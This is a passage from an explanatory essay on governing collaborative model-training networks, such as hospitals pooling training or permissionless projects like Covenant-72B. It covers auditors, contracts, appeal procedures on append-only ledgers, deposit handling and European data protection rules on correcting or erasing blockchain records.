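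Most importantly, a contract can let an auditor check evidence that the members can't show one another. Ten hospitals with private scans can't settle an accusation as BTARD does, but they could appoint an auditor to visit the accused hospital, repeat its training on site and report only whether the result matches. The auditor could also check whether the scans are genuine and show children, which no calculation can establish. The hospitals would have to trust the auditor, but with a much narrower task than running all the training, and they could choose a different one for each dispute.

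Contracts also have weaknesses. A court case across several countries may take years, by which time the training has finished, and a small clinic may be unable to afford one. The founders write the terms, so they can make it easy for themselves to expel other members. They can set admission rules that keep out a competitor, and a rejected applicant has no contract to enforce.

This last problem is the best argument for a permissionless network. Nobody needed Covenant AI's approval to contribute to Covenant-72B, and Covenant AI could leave Bittensor and continue its work elsewhere. The freedom to leave puts some pressure on whoever holds the keys. But leaving is a crude remedy, because the participants and investors who stayed bore much of the harm from Dare's exit, though they had made no decision in the dispute. In the statements The Block reports, neither Dare nor Steeves points to any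 agreement that required notice, reasons or a hearing, and the two argued their case on social media.

For ten hospitals that know one another, the permissioned model seems clearly better. They need few newcomers, they have assets a court can reach, and their disputes will often concern data that nobody is allowed to publish. A project for thousands of volunteers can't negotiate a contract with each one, but it could still publish the grounds for removal, announce changes in advance and name someone to hear complaints. None of these steps requires members to be known or approved.

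### Appeals on a record that nobody can erase

An appeal needs a reviewer who wasn't one of the original judges. If nine hospitals eject a children's hospital because its updates look strange, and then hear its appeal themselves, they will probably reach the same verdict. PoCQ's challenges can expose a lie, but they don't help a party whose numbers really are unusual, because that party needs a reviewer who can ask why they are unusual.

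The members also have to decide how to treat the accused while an appeal is pending. They could let it keep submitting updates but leave these out of the average, much as BTARD does with newcomers on probation. A poisoner could then do no damage, and an honest hospital could return without delay if it won. A free-rider would still benefit if it kept receiving the model, so the members might withhold new versions until the appeal was decided. An appeal against a five-round suspension will usually be decided too late to recover the missed rounds.

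An appeal may still be worth winning because the accusation stays on the record. Nobody can delete a mistaken accusation from an append-only ledger, so a correction has to be a new entry saying the old one was wrong. Anyone who reads only the first entry will be misled, and software that simply counts accusations will include the mistaken one. If a hospital in PoCQ is cleared after its first suspension but the program still counts that suspension, its next one will last ten rounds instead of five. The correcting entry must therefore also reset the count.

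If a smart contract takes a party's deposit and immediately shares it among the validators, a successful appeal can restore the deposit only if the validators pay it back or someone else covers the loss. It would be simpler to hold the money until the appeal period ends.

When the accused is a person, such as a volunteer who lends a home computer, data protection law also applies. A key or account number is personal data if somebody can link it to an individual. European law gives individuals, but not hospitals or companies, the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, erased.

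The French data protection authority, CNIL, accepted in *Solutions for a Responsible Use of the Blockchain in the Context of Personal Data* (2018) that a new transaction can correct an earlier one, even though the earlier one remains visible. The European Data Protection Board took a stricter view in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on Processing of Personal Data through Blockchain Technologies*, released for consultation in April 2025. It advises against storing personal data on a blockchain where this would conflict with data protection principles, and does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. It warns that if the designers did not provide for erasure, complying with an erasure request might mean deleting the whole blockchain.

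European law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The person can usually demand human review, and CNIL applies this right to smart contracts even after they have run. An automatic removal might qualify if it deprives somebody of a regular income, but probably not if they only lose a place in a hobby project.

A federation whose members are individuals could keep the text of each accusation off the ledger and record only a hash of the text combined with a secret random number. If the accused won an appeal, the administrators would delete both the text and the number, and nobody could work out from the hash what the accusation had been. But nobody could then check whether the appeal was decided correctly, or notice that the same accuser had made false accusations before.
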